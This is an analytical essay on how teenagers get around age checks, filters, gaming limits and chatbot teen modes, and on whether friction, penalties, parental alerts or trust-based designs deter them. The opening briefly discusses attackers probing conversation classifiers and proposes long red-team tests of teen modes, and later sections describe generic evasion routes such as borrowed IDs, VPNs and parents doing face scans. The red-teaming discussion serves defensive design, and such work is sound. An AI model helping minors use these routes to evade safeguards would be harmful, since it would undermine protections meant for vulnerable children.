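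In January 2026, Anthropic described newer classifiers that judge each reply in the context of the whole conversation, because attackers had found weaknesses in classifiers that examined outputs in isolation. A classifier that scores a distressed teenager's messages one at a time has the same weakness, which the teenager may expose unintentionally. Developers also learned a lot from paying skilled people to attack the complete system over many hours. They could test teen modes the same way. Testers would try to get out of the teen account as well as past its refusals, and would keep one conversation going for weeks.

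It would be a mistake to make filters for teenagers as strict as those for dangerous pathogens. Very few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with pathogens, so a developer can block even loosely related questions and inconvenience only some biologists, whom it can approve individually. But teenagers have good reasons to ask about sex, food, drugs and despair, and the ones most at risk may have the most reason to ask. A filter that broad would block a girl's question about whether her friend's dieting is dangerous.

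Bans are also poorly suited to teenagers at risk of self-harm. Closing the account of someone who asks for help with a weapon makes sense, even if he can open another. The teenage attacker in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had allegedly returned to ChatGPT after a ban, according to Malwarebytes. A 15-year-old banned for repeatedly seeking advice on self-harm could return just as easily, but her new account would have no linked parent and no record of what she said before.

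## Making circumvention slower and more costly

Many teenagers who could get round a safeguard don't bother, because what it blocks isn't worth the trouble to them. Friction-based designs, which slow people down without shutting them out, depend on this.

### When an attempt is worth the trouble

Economists describe the choice with a simple rule, which Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. A person tries to get past a safeguard when

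*p* × *B* > *E* + *q* × *L*.

Here *B* is what access is worth to her, *p* is her chance of getting it, *E* is the effort of trying, *q* is the chance that someone catches her, and *L* is what she loses if they do. The rule separates the things that a designer can change, although a 14-year-old doesn't actually do this calculation and may badly misjudge her chances.

It helps to measure every deterrent in minutes of inconvenience. Suppose an app is closed to 100 teenagers, and there is no penalty yet for trying to get in. If they were sure of succeeding, fifty who are only curious would put up with 5 minutes of inconvenience, thirty with 30 minutes, fifteen with two hours and five with 20 hours.

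| Check | Effort | Chance of success | Teenagers who try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed birth date | 1 minute | 95% | 100 |
| Harder check | 20 minutes | 50% | 20 |
| Harder check, after a friend's tip | 5 minutes | 80% | 50 |

The harder check puts off 80 of the 100. For the 30 with a moderate interest, getting in is worth 30 minutes of effort, so a 50% chance of it is worth only 15, and an attempt takes 20. The other 20 teenagers still try, and those who fail have the same reason to try again, so most of them will probably get in. Then one of them tells a friend how. The tip reduces the effort and improves the odds, so 30 more teenagers now find it worth trying, even though the check hasn't changed.

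A penalty can deter some of them. Suppose losing an account is as bad as an hour of bother. If the company catches one cheat in five, the expected loss is 12 minutes, and all fifty still try. If it catches half of them, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and the thirty drop out. To deter the last five at that rate of detection, the penalty would have to equal about 32 hours of bother, which would be extremely harsh on the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

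Doubling the penalty has the same effect in this rule as doubling the chance of being caught. But criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and there is little reason to expect teenagers to be different.

### Delays, repeat checks and locks

In the government's survey of British children, 71% of those who had pretended to be older to pass an age check said it was easy, as did 64% of those who had changed their apparent location. DSIT also found that, among children who had encountered each kind of check, 86% thought uploading an ID was effective at stopping people their age, compared with 73% for face scans and 50% for typing a birth date. A check that looks hard to get past may therefore deter some children who could do it, at least until they hear from someone who has.

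A waiting period can reduce the benefit of getting around a safeguard, because some wishes don't last. A boy who wants to see a clip that everyone mentioned at lunch may have lost interest by the next day. If a service made every user wait 24 hours before a change of age setting took effect, the delay could stop him while barely inconveniencing an adult who wanted a permanent change. It would do almost nothing to deter a girl whose friends are all on the app, because she would still want to join them the next day.

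When a service repeats a check, a young person has to keep getting past it. Suppose a girl's older brother agrees to do her face scan nine times out of ten, and the service checks her every month and closes the account at the first failure. After a year, her chance of still having the account is 0.9¹², or about 28%. But some helpers may be willing to do many scans. Fortune (2021) reported that one Chinese gaming account, which people suspected a child of using, had passed 17 face checks.

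Locks on a phone or in an app store make it harder to get around safeguards on many services at once. A parent can require a code to install an app, change the age setting or extend a time limit. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a child guessing at random needs about 5,000 tries on average, which takes about 14 hours at ten seconds a try. If the phone makes her wait an hour after each wrong guess, it takes about 200 days. The lock doesn't slow down a child who has seen a parent type the code.

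Such a lock covers only the device it is on. A child can borrow a friend's tablet, and blocking an app may leave the same service open in a web browser. The lock also protects only children whose parents switch it on. In the DSIT survey, 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds and 22% of parents of 16- and 17-year-olds said they didn't try to limit what their children did online. Lueks and colleagues report that Germany has reformed its youth protection law to require providers of operating systems and app stores to build in parental controls. This reduces the effort for parents.

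Threatening to close an account works best on someone with a lot to lose, such as years of photos and messages. It does little to deter a child who keeps a spare account, as one girl in the Melbourne focus groups did.

### Children who are not trying to get past anything

Much of the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent comes to children who weren't looking for it. DSIT's researchers asked children about the last time they saw each kind of harmful material. Of those who had seen content promoting unrealistic bodies, 74% had come across it while scrolling, and only 7% had searched for it. For violent content the figures were 66% and 8%, and for self-harm content 57% and 13%.

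A safe default, meaning a protective setting that applies unless someone changes it, can help these children even if they could switch it off in ten seconds. A teenage girl who never wanted to see violent videos, for example, has no reason to change a setting that leaves them out of her feed.

Defaults will probably do less to prevent exposure to pornography than to violent content, because less of the exposure is accidental. Among children who had seen explicit sexual content, 40% came across it while scrolling and 25% searched for it, a ratio of less than two to one. For violent content, the ratio was about eight to one. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions*, a study of ways to prevent adolescents' exposure to pornography, notes that accidental viewing may do more harm than deliberate viewing because of the shock. If so, preventing an accidental viewing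 does more good than preventing a deliberate one.

The scrolling figures probably overstate what a default could do. A child whose parent is nearby may prefer to say that something just appeared rather than admit searching for it. Feeds also respond to what people watch, so a boy who lingers over fights will see more of them without searching, and he may well turn the setting off. A filtered feed also doesn't stop material that arrives in a message. Eighteen per cent of boys who had seen self-harm content said somebody had sent it to them directly, compared with 7% of girls.

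### What children say would stop them

DSIT also reports on 823 children who had got round an age check. They were asked what might make them less likely to do it again, and could choose several answers.

| Deterrent | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get round or seem more accurate | 44% |
| Worry about a permanent ban from an account | 40% |
| Parents being told if they try | 39% |
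| A better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Worry about getting into trouble with parents | 36% |
| Nothing | 12% |

DSIT's summary says that "a large majority" chose each of the top three, but none of them reached half.

These answers are weak evidence of what would work. It is easy to tick a box about how one might behave in future, and doing so doesn't show how much less likely a child would be to try. The most popular answer is also close to a truism, since children will get round a check less often if it is harder to get round. The question also went only to children whom the existing obstacles had failed to stop. Some of the 43% who had never tried may have stayed away for fear of a ban or of their parents, and their answers would be better evidence about deterrence.

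The same children's awareness of risk is a reason to doubt the fourth answer, because it hadn't stopped them. Nearly half knew they might see upsetting content, and only 6% said that none of the listed risks applied to them. Researchers can learn more from cases where a government added friction and someone measured how people responded.

### China's limits on gaming

China has gone further than any other country in limiting how long young people can play online games. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play for only 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. Players register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. The obvious workaround is to use an adult's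 number.

*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that the 2021 rule changed behaviour. Wang used a national household survey and a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, who were not under the rule, from the change among 16- and 17-year-olds, who were. In a draft of the paper, Wang estimated that high-school students' time online fell by 56 minutes a day, about a fifth of the previous average. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%.

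That is a large effect for a rule that anyone can evade with a parent's identity number. The schedule may have helped. Wang notes that it concentrated young people's play into the same hour, and the most popular games are played in teams. A boy who uses his father's identity number on a Tuesday afternoon may find none of his friends online, so the rule makes cheating less rewarding as well as harder.

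Wang found no detectable improvement in school results and no clear gains in study time or physical health, which the government had hoped the extra time would bring. There were some signs of lower mental wellbeing. The comparison assumes that the two age groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is uncertain because the older group is closer to university entrance exams. Among all 16- to 19-year-olds, including those not in high school, time online still fell, but the effect on gaming was small and could have been due to chance.

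A much larger study seems to contradict this. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 limits began. The study classed an account as heavy in any week when someone used it for more than four hours a day on six days. The share of heavy accounts rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%, as it did in many other countries at the time. It also rose after the 2021 rule.

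But the data didn't include players' ages, and most players are adults. Zendle and colleagues cite the games company Tencent, which said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also accounted for 6.4% of the heavy accounts, and the law had stopped them all, the share would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, which is less than it ordinarily varied from week to week. Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, but a completely effective policy could have produced much the same figures. Their data also came mainly from smaller developers' games, and young players may have moved to those games when the big companies began to enforce the rules.

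Surveys of young players give a rough idea of how many cheat. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, questioned 430 pupils who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Fourteen per cent said they used a family member's identity when a game was closed to them, and 3% said they rented an account. The cheats had been playing for an average of 265 minutes a day, compared with 211 for the whole group. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since friction fails to stop the people who value access most.

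Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that the study had ignored the 2019 limits. Anyone who played for two hours every day was already breaking them, so the sample consisted of experienced evaders rather than ordinary keen players. The omission is serious, but it makes the result more striking. If 85% of those who had evaded the old rule really obeyed the stricter one, friction had worked on people who knew how to get round it. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, the reply by Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), reported 94% compliance among 2,715 pupils of all kinds and a 17-minute fall in daily play, from 60 minutes to 44.

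All these figures depend on pupils admitting to an offence in a survey that their teachers had introduced. Other reports that Wang cites put the share of minors using a parent's account at about a third. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found that gaming fell, from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, among rural adolescents with high scores for smartphone addiction. But the study had no comparison group, and people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower later anyway. The evidence suggests that the 2021 rule substantially reduced gaming, and that a minority, between a twentieth and a third, got round it.

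### South Korea's midnight curfew

From November 2011, South Korea required companies to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., mainly so that they would sleep. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) compared about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, using national surveys from 2011 to 2015. In 2012, the younger group's time online fell by 3.6 minutes a day more than the older group's. By 2014, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The curfew had no measurable effect on sleep or internet addiction.

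An average can hide a larger effect on a few people. If 6% of the younger group had been playing after midnight, and the curfew took an hour a night from each of them, the group's average would fall by 3.6 minutes a night. Those children should then have slept more at first, but if any did, there were too few of them to show up in the results.

The curfew also didn't apply to games on phones, so a child could keep playing by switching devices. TheGamer quotes the culture ministry as saying that the curfew became less effective as teenagers moved to phone games. China's rules covered phones, computers and consoles, which may explain much of the difference between the two countries' results.

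The government announced in 2021 that it would abolish the curfew because it was out of date and having no positive effect (Bahk, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). Lawmakers repealed it that November, as The Korea Times (2021) reported in *National Assembly votes to repeal decade-old anti-online gaming rule for minors*. Parents and children could still ask for limits at hours they chose.

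### Filters at home and at school

An internet filter on a home network makes pornography harder to reach for everyone in the house. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash tested whether filters reduce what adolescents see. They first analysed existing data on 13,176 people in the European Union, then studied 1,004 British adolescents and their caregivers, using an analysis plan registered in advance. In both datasets, caregivers reported whether they used a filter and young people reported what they had seen.

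In the first study, between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual material, according to Przybylski, whom The Swaddle quotes. That means exposure was about 1 to 6 percentage points lower in homes with filters (1/77 to 1/17). The second study, which was the better test, found no significant protection. An earlier study by the same two researchers, based on 1,030 interviews in British homes, found that filters didn't reduce young people's recent bad experiences online either, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, where both worked.

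These studies compared families that had chosen filters with families that hadn't. Parents may install a filter because their son has already found something, which would make filters look less useful than they are. The 2018 studies also measured whether a young person had seen sexual material, not how often, so a filter that cut a boy's exposure from every night to once a month would count as a failure. Still, a strong effect should have been visible. Its absence is not surprising, because a home filter doesn't cover a phone on a mobile network or a device at a friend's house.

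Schools have the same problem. *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*, a study of urban American teenagers, mainly Black and Hispanic, found that 10% had viewed pornography in a public high school. Their state required schools to filter the internet, but some such laws cover only the school's own computers, not pupils' phones. In both places, the strength of the filter is less of a problem than how easily teenagers can avoid it.

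### Smaller packs of paracetamol

The most encouraging evidence for friction comes from medicine. Paracetamol, a common painkiller, is dangerous in overdose. In September 1998 the UK limited packs to 32 tablets in most pharmacy sales and 16 in other shops. The limit reduces how much people have at home in a crisis, though they can still buy the drug. This matters because many people in a suicidal crisis act on impulse and no longer want to die once it has passed.

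*UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) compared deaths and records from liver units and general hospitals before and after the change. Suicides involving paracetamol or salicylates such as aspirin fell by 22% in the following year, and the reduction lasted for the next two. People who survived overdoses had also taken fewer tablets, according to a summary of the study. A later analysis compared deaths from paracetamol with the number expected from the earlier trend and found a long-term fall of 43%, Medical Xpress (2013) reported, though an average of 121 people a year were still dying. The researchers called for even smaller packs and stronger enforcement.

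The main criticism is that deaths involving antidepressants, which the pack limits didn't cover, fell similarly in the years after 1998, so a wider trend may account for part of the decline in paracetamol deaths. But this also suggests that large numbers of people didn't simply switch from paracetamol to other drugs, because deaths from those drugs should then have risen.

Limits on pack size seem to have done more good than home filters, although both are easy to get round. One probable reason is that a delay can outlast the wish to act in a crisis, while a teenager's wish to be where her friends are lasts longer. The limits also apply everywhere, to every buyer, without anyone having to install them.

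### A bottle cap tested on children

Child-resistant packaging is a clear example of friction used as a safeguard. An adult can open the bottle with a push and a twist, but a small child usually can't. Unusually, makers have to test the packaging on the people it is meant to stop. American rules, which have close equivalents in other countries, require tests with up to 200 children aged about three and a half to just over four.

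The tester gives the children, working in pairs, five minutes to open the package. The tester then shows them how to do it without explaining, tells any who haven't used their teeth that they may, and gives them another five minutes. The package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still haven't opened it by the end. At least 90% of a separate panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must also be able to open it and close it again.

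The standard for child-resistant packaging accepts that as many as one child in five will get the package open. The cap is still useful because it gives an adult time to notice. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at America's product safety regulator, estimated in 1996 that such packaging had reduced young children's deaths from swallowing prescription medicines by up to 45%.

A regulator could give a face scan to 200 volunteers aged 13 to 15, count how many passed in ten minutes, then show them the best-known trick and count again. The second count would measure how well the check works after teenagers learn a trick from a friend. Few age checks have faced a test like this. The pass mark would have to be much stricter than for child-resistant bottle caps, because teenagers teach one another tricks far more than four-year-olds do. The testers would also have to use tricks that were already widely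 known, to avoid spreading new ones.

### Who bears the cost of friction

Friction may not stop the people who need it most. In China, the heaviest players were the most likely to evade a rule meant to prevent addiction, and such a rule is of limited use if it mainly stops children who were never close to addiction. This objection is strong where the harm comes from a lasting compulsion, but much weaker where it comes from impulse or accident. A small obstacle may stop a vulnerable person in a crisis, and a child who comes across a violent video by accident wasn't trying to find it.

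Restrictions can also push young people towards other activities, which is a drawback, though not always a large one. When a game was closed to them, 59% of the heavy players studied by Zhou and colleagues watched short videos and 23% played games without limits, although 36% played sport. *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang's draft study of iPhone app data, found that use of social media and e-books rose as gaming fell. The study inferred use from estimates of apps' revenue and downloads, and compared games with other apps. If young people moved from games to those other apps, the comparison counts each of them twice, as a loss to games and a gain elsewhere, which exaggerates the fall in gaming. The move may not have done any good, since an hour of short videos may well be worse for a 13-year-old than an hour of a team game with friends.

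Most friction also slows adults down. Suppose a check takes two minutes, 40 million adults do it once a year, and it keeps 200,000 children away from something harmful. That takes about 1.3 million hours of adults' time, or nearly seven hours for each child. Many people would think this worthwhile to keep a child off a site where strangers approach children, but not to keep her out of a mildly rude game. Designers can reduce the time adults lose by putting the obstacle where few of them will meet it, for example on changing a protective setting rather than on every visit.

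Adults who find a safeguard tiresome may also disable it. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that child-resistant caps had made some parents careless, and that others left bottles open because the caps were awkward. Later rules added older adults to the test panel partly to address this. A mother whose phone interrupts her with ten requests a day may likewise give her son the code to stop them.

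Obstacles can also give children practice in evasion. A child may take 20 minutes to set up a VPN, but only a few seconds to get past the next blocked site. In the DSIT survey, 56% of children who had ever used a VPN had got round an age check, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. Among those who had set up a VPN themselves, the figure was 71%. Age explains only part of the gap, but the figures can't show that practice explains the rest, because children who are keen to get round restrictions will probably both use VPNs and evade age checks.

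There is good reason not to block things that hardly matter, because blocking them can lead children to install tools that also get past age checks. Of the children who used a VPN to reach particular sites, apps or games, 40% said that their school or home network had blocked what they wanted. That is about 3% of all children. Some of them were probably looking for something harmful. But if a school blocks a harmless puzzle game and a 12-year-old installs a VPN to play it at lunch, she can use the same VPN on the next age check she meets.

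## Designs that rely on trust

Some young people don't try to get around a safeguard because they accept the reason for it. A 14-year-old girl in Internet Matters' focus groups said she scrolls past age checks: "If it's not made for a certain age group, then there's no point." A friend's tip about fooling a face scan wouldn't make her want to get in.

Trust can also help parents learn about problems that a filter misses. Suppose a man whom a girl met in a game is now threatening her on a different app. A filter covers only the service it runs on, but the girl can tell her father the whole story. He can help only if she tells him, and she is less likely to do that if she expects him to shout at her and take her phone away.

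Trust-based safeguards come in at least four designs.

| Design | What adults provide | What the young person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts and alerts | A parent's account connected to the teenager's, with some controls and warnings of serious danger | Keep using the linked account |
| Graduated access | More features at each age | Be honest about her age, and wait |
| Rules made together | Limits that adults work out with young people | Keep to the agreement |
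| Confidential help | Someone to talk to who won't automatically tell her parents | Ask for help |

Most of the relevant research is about ordinary family life, and some of it is older than smartphones, so applying it to age checks and chatbots takes some guesswork.

### How parents find out

By the late 1990s, many psychologists believed that parents could keep teenagers out of trouble by monitoring them closely. Television adverts asked parents whether they knew where their children were at 10 o'clock. The belief rested on surveys in which teenagers with well-informed parents broke fewer rules. But according to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, most of those surveys had measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out. A mother may know where her son is without having checked, because he told her.

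In a 2000 study of 14-year-olds in Sweden, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr compared three possible sources of parents' knowledge about their children: what the children told them, what the parents asked, and rules that required the children to say where they were going. What parents knew had much more to do with what their children told them than with questions or rules.

Other researchers have since found much the same in a more recent group of Swedish teenagers. In *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, disclosure was again the strongest predictor of parents' knowledge, and parents often overestimated how much they knew.

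It is less clear what makes teenagers talk. In their first surveys, Stattin and Kerr questioned each family only once, so they couldn't tell whether talking kept teenagers out of trouble or well-behaved teenagers had less to hide. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add that the two researchers called the disclosure voluntary, although only one of their questions was about willingness to tell.

To see what comes first, researchers have to question the same teenagers repeatedly. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries, including Sweden, Kenya and the Philippines, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted how much the teenagers later disclosed. But when the researchers left out the survey items about keeping secrets and counted only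 what teenagers volunteered, parents who asked more questions did hear more later. Perhaps asking gets teenagers to talk about their day but not about what they want to hide, in which case it won't do much to uncover a secret account.

*Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* gives a more hopeful answer, using a different method. Families in which parents ask a lot may just be closer than others, so the study compared each family with itself over time. When parents asked more, their children told them more, and the reverse was also true. This comparison rules out lasting differences between families as the explanation, but a change during the study, such as a move to a new school, could still have affected both how much parents asked and how much children told them.

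Getting into trouble can also make teenagers more secretive. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011) surveyed 2,941 high-school students every year for four years and found that parents' knowledge and teenagers' problem behaviour each predicted the other. A parent may therefore know little because the child was already in difficulty and stopped talking about it.

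In Internet Matters' survey, 37% of children who didn't discuss their online lives with their parents had got round an age check, compared with 26% of those who did. Internet Matters suggests that open communication may encourage safer behaviour, but children who have got round a check also have a reason to avoid the subject, so the cause is uncertain here too. Even if talking explained the whole gap, about nine families would have to start talking to stop one child getting round a check (1/0.11).

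Parents often know when their child has got past an age check. DSIT matched parents' answers with their children's and found that 14% of all the parents were unaware that their child had done so. Since 39% of children had got past a check, parents knew in nearly two-thirds of cases. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who had got past one, about two in five had a parent who didn't know. These figures may overstate how much parents know, because a child whose parents don't know is probably less likely to admit it in a survey.

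### When rules backfire

Teenagers object to some rules more than others. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe American research in which teenagers and their parents often disagreed about which parts of a teenager's life parents should regulate. Teenagers were more likely to resist attempts to monitor things they considered personal. They may therefore resist a rule against meeting strangers from the internet less than a rule about which friends they can message, even if the same app enforces both.

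In a 2009 experiment, Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver had American teenagers read about imaginary parents who used either moderate or high control. The teenagers took high control to mean that the parents were intrusive and that the child mattered less to them, and they reacted worst when the control concerned personal matters. Because the researchers set the level of control in each story, it probably caused the difference in reactions. However, teenagers' opinions about imaginary parents may not predict whether they would disobey their own.

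In a follow-up of real families with Swedish teenagers, parents' rules predicted less rule-breaking later, but also lower self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring predicted that teenagers would feel overcontrolled, and those who felt this way went on to break more rules and have more symptoms of depression. Selçuk and colleagues found a similar sequence with *psychological control*, which means getting a child to comply through guilt or by withdrawing affection. Teenagers who reported more of it went on to feel more overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled went on to tell their parents less.

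These two studies are stronger than a one-time survey because they followed changes over time, but neither randomly assigned families to a parenting style. Selçuk and colleagues also relied entirely on teenagers' own reports, and a 15-year-old who is already hiding something may experience an ordinary question as an interrogation.

As an alternative, psychologists usually recommend *autonomy support*, which broadly means explaining the reasons for a rule, taking the child's view seriously and giving her some choice. Parents can still set limits. For example, a father can refuse to let his 12-year-old livestream but let her choose which game to play with her friends instead.

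One way to do this is for parents and children to make rules together. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall "suspect" that such rules work better, and that children are more likely to follow rules that became routine before adolescence. Both ideas are plausible, but they are offered as ideas for future research, so a designer who relies on them risks being wrong.

In ChatGPT for Teens, either the teenager or a parent can choose hours when Study Mode, which gives hints, is on by default. A 15-year-old who sets these hours herself is limiting her own use, in the way a gambler does by signing up to a self-exclusion register. If her mother sets them without asking her, the feature is a restriction imposed on her, as an age check is.

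An agreement is harder to make across a platform than within a family. A girl who helped to write her family's rules has given her word to people she knows. If a company consults 50 teenagers about its age limit, those 50 may feel some commitment to the result, but millions of other teenagers never agreed to it. They may still find the rule more sensible because people their own age helped to write it. That could matter to teenagers like those in the Melbourne focus groups, some of whom thought the platforms were only pretending to try.

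### Access that grows with age

A single age limit gives a young person a lot to gain by cheating. Suppose a girl has just turned 14 and can't use a social network until she is 16. If full access is worth one point a month to her, getting in now is worth 24 points. Suppose instead that at 14 the service gives her half of what she wants, such as messaging people she knows, and at 15 it gives her three-quarters. Cheating would then gain her only half a point a month for the first year and a quarter of a point a month for the second, or 9 points. She has much less reason to cheat, and more to lose if the company closes her account.

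This works only if the features she gets first are the safer ones. If she mainly wants to talk to strangers, and strangers are the main danger, the service can't give her part of what she wants without much of the risk. Each new step also adds an age limit that younger users may want to get past.

Graduated access with several age steps also requires a service to know a user's age more precisely than a single limit does. With the 3-year error used earlier to illustrate face scans, scans would estimate a 14-year-old to be older than a 15-year-old about 41% of the time. A passport would prove a child's age, but many children that age would need a parent to provide one. In practice, yearly steps would rely on what a child or parent says, so graduated access counts as a trust-based design even when software enforces it.

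Many parents already do something similar by gradually handing over decisions to the child, which Tilton-Weaver and Marshall call "governance transfer". But the child's readiness is not always the reason. In a Dutch study that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite, parents relaxed their control between the ages of 13 and 16 while delinquency was rising and teenagers were telling their parents less. Some of those parents may have been giving up. A service that loosens its limits on a birthday at least follows a schedule that everyone knew in advance.

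### Parents who help with circumvention

Trusting parents means assuming that they support the safeguard, and many don't. Internet Matters found that 17% of parents had helped their child get past an age check, and another 9% had allowed it or ignored it. In DSIT's survey, only 4% of children said a parent had helped.

The two surveys asked different people different questions. The 4% apparently comes from children who had got round a check and were asked where they learned to do it. Ten per cent of them named a parent, or about 4% of all children. A boy who heard about a trick from a friend and then asked his mother to do the face scan would probably name the friend.

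Internet Matters asked parents. A father might count the time he entered a false birth date for his son, while the son might have forgotten it or not see it as getting round a check because he had permission. The children in that survey were also younger (9 to 16, compared with 11 to 17), and younger children need more help.

The size of the gap suggests that it comes more from differences in the surveys' questions than from differences between the families. In the Internet Matters survey, 32% of children said they had got round a check in the past two months. If that group included every child whose parents had helped, parents would have helped more than half of those children, compared with one in ten in DSIT's survey. The 4% therefore probably underestimates how many parents help, while the 17% may include help that few children would report.

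DSIT also concludes that parents help with VPNs far more often than with getting round age checks. It appears to base this on comparing the 4% of *all* children whose parents had helped them get round age checks with the 22% of *VPN users* whose parents had helped set up a VPN. That 22% is only about 6% of all children, so the difference is small.

Some parents may weaken a safeguard without meaning to. In homes where a parent had set up a VPN for every device, 35% of the children who used a VPN were using that one. Such a VPN may stop British age checks from appearing for a 12-year-old who has never tried to avoid one.

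Parents who deliberately helped their children get past age checks usually thought they understood the risk. One mother told Internet Matters that she had helped her 13-year-old get into a game because she knew the game and was happy with it. That may be a reasonable judgement about a game. Although the age check failed, the child trusted her enough to ask instead of going behind her back.

In a second, more worrying case, a 12-year-old girl got her mother to enter the mother's own ID so that the girl could livestream on TikTok. "She says it's because she trusts me," the girl said, adding that she doesn't show her face, to avoid a ban. Even if her mother knows exactly what she streams, she can't know everyone who might watch. Passing as an adult may also remove protections that her mother has never heard of. A service could reduce this problem by letting a parent approve one game or feature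 while the account stays registered to a child.

### Alerts to parents

An alert gives parents information that their teenager may not have shared. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI says that parents with linked accounts can also set "quiet hours". It had expanded the alerts a month earlier. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes new alerts that notify parents when OpenAI has deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. A banned teenager can return on a new account, but his parents will still know that something is wrong.

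Neither announcement includes figures on how many families have linked their accounts, how many alerts OpenAI has sent or how many were false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how well the alerts work. Internet Matters found that 64% of parents had noticed new or improved parental controls on their child's accounts, but that figure doesn't measure how many used them. Some parents may also not know that their child has an account to link. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, 64% of parents didn't know that their teenager had used generative AI.

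Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, asked 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 what they would want to know. They had an AI model write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, then chose 12 that parents in a pilot had found realistic but disagreed about. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in his room without getting caught. In another, he wants a really mean joke to use on someone at school.

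Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert when the system flagged something. Thirteen wanted access to full transcripts, eight wanted summaries, and only one wanted to sit with the child throughout. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. Some thought a teenager should be able to ask about sensitive matters without a parent always reading along, while others said safety should override privacy.

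These numbers reflect what a small group of parents said they would like after seeing a series of worrying examples, not what parents would do if they received a real alert at work. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't interview any children or test whether children could get round the controls.

Many of the parents wanted alerts about more than OpenAI's "limited high-risk situations", but wider alerts would bring more false alarms. If a teenager sent 30 messages a day and the system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, her parents would get about one false alarm a year on average. If the system also flagged cruel jokes and questions about fire, and made ten times as many mistakes as a result, they would get about 11 a year. Some parents would stop reading the alerts, and others would question their child almost every month about something the child hadn't done.

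### When alerts discourage teenagers from talking

Alerts can protect teenagers by discouraging them from breaking rules and by bringing help. Fear of an alert may deter some teenagers, since 39% of the rule-breakers in DSIT's research named parental notification as a deterrent. But the same fear may stop a teenager from writing anything that would trigger an alert and bring help.

Suppose 100 teenagers with linked accounts are in serious trouble. Thirty would tell a parent, 40 would tell only the chatbot, and the other 30 would tell nobody. The system detects half of what they tell the chatbot.

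| | Tell a parent | Parent learns from an alert | Parents who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Alerts, and nobody changes their behaviour | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Half of the 40 stop confiding in the chatbot | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ten more teenagers also stop telling their parents | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In the last row, the same number of parents know as would without alerts, and 20 teenagers have stopped telling even the chatbot. A company that measured only how accurately it detected danger would not notice this, because its software still catches half of what teenagers write.

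No study cited here has measured how teenagers respond to chatbot alerts, but research on families suggests that the problem is real. According to *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression*, secrecy is normal in adolescence, particularly when young people expect bad consequences, and it depends partly on trust at home. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that teenagers withhold information to avoid punishment or unwanted control, and that angry reactions don't help when a teenager admits to misbehaving.

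The response to an alert probably matters as much as the alert itself. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an alert should prompt a short conversation between parent and child. If the parent then needs to see more, the service would tell the child, and would reduce the parent's access again once the concern had passed. They haven't tested this, but it fits the evidence that teenagers resist control that seems intrusive. It would also help to tell teenagers in advance what triggers an alert and exactly what their parents would see. Some could use this information to avoid the triggers, but secret rules would do more damage to trust once someone discovered them.

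### Help that doesn't go through parents

Some children are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert. If a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt himself because his father beats him, alerting his father could make things worse. A girl who is questioning her sexuality may be safe at home only as long as her parents don't know. Software can't reliably identify which homes are safe, and a parent's consent to link an account doesn't prove that the home is safe.

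A service could let a teenager choose an adult other than a parent to receive alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. That might protect a boy with a violent father, but a parent could reasonably object to a company telling someone else about their child's crisis first. An abuser outside the immediate family might also persuade a child to choose him. The service would be safer if it checked who the adult is and offered a professional as the default.

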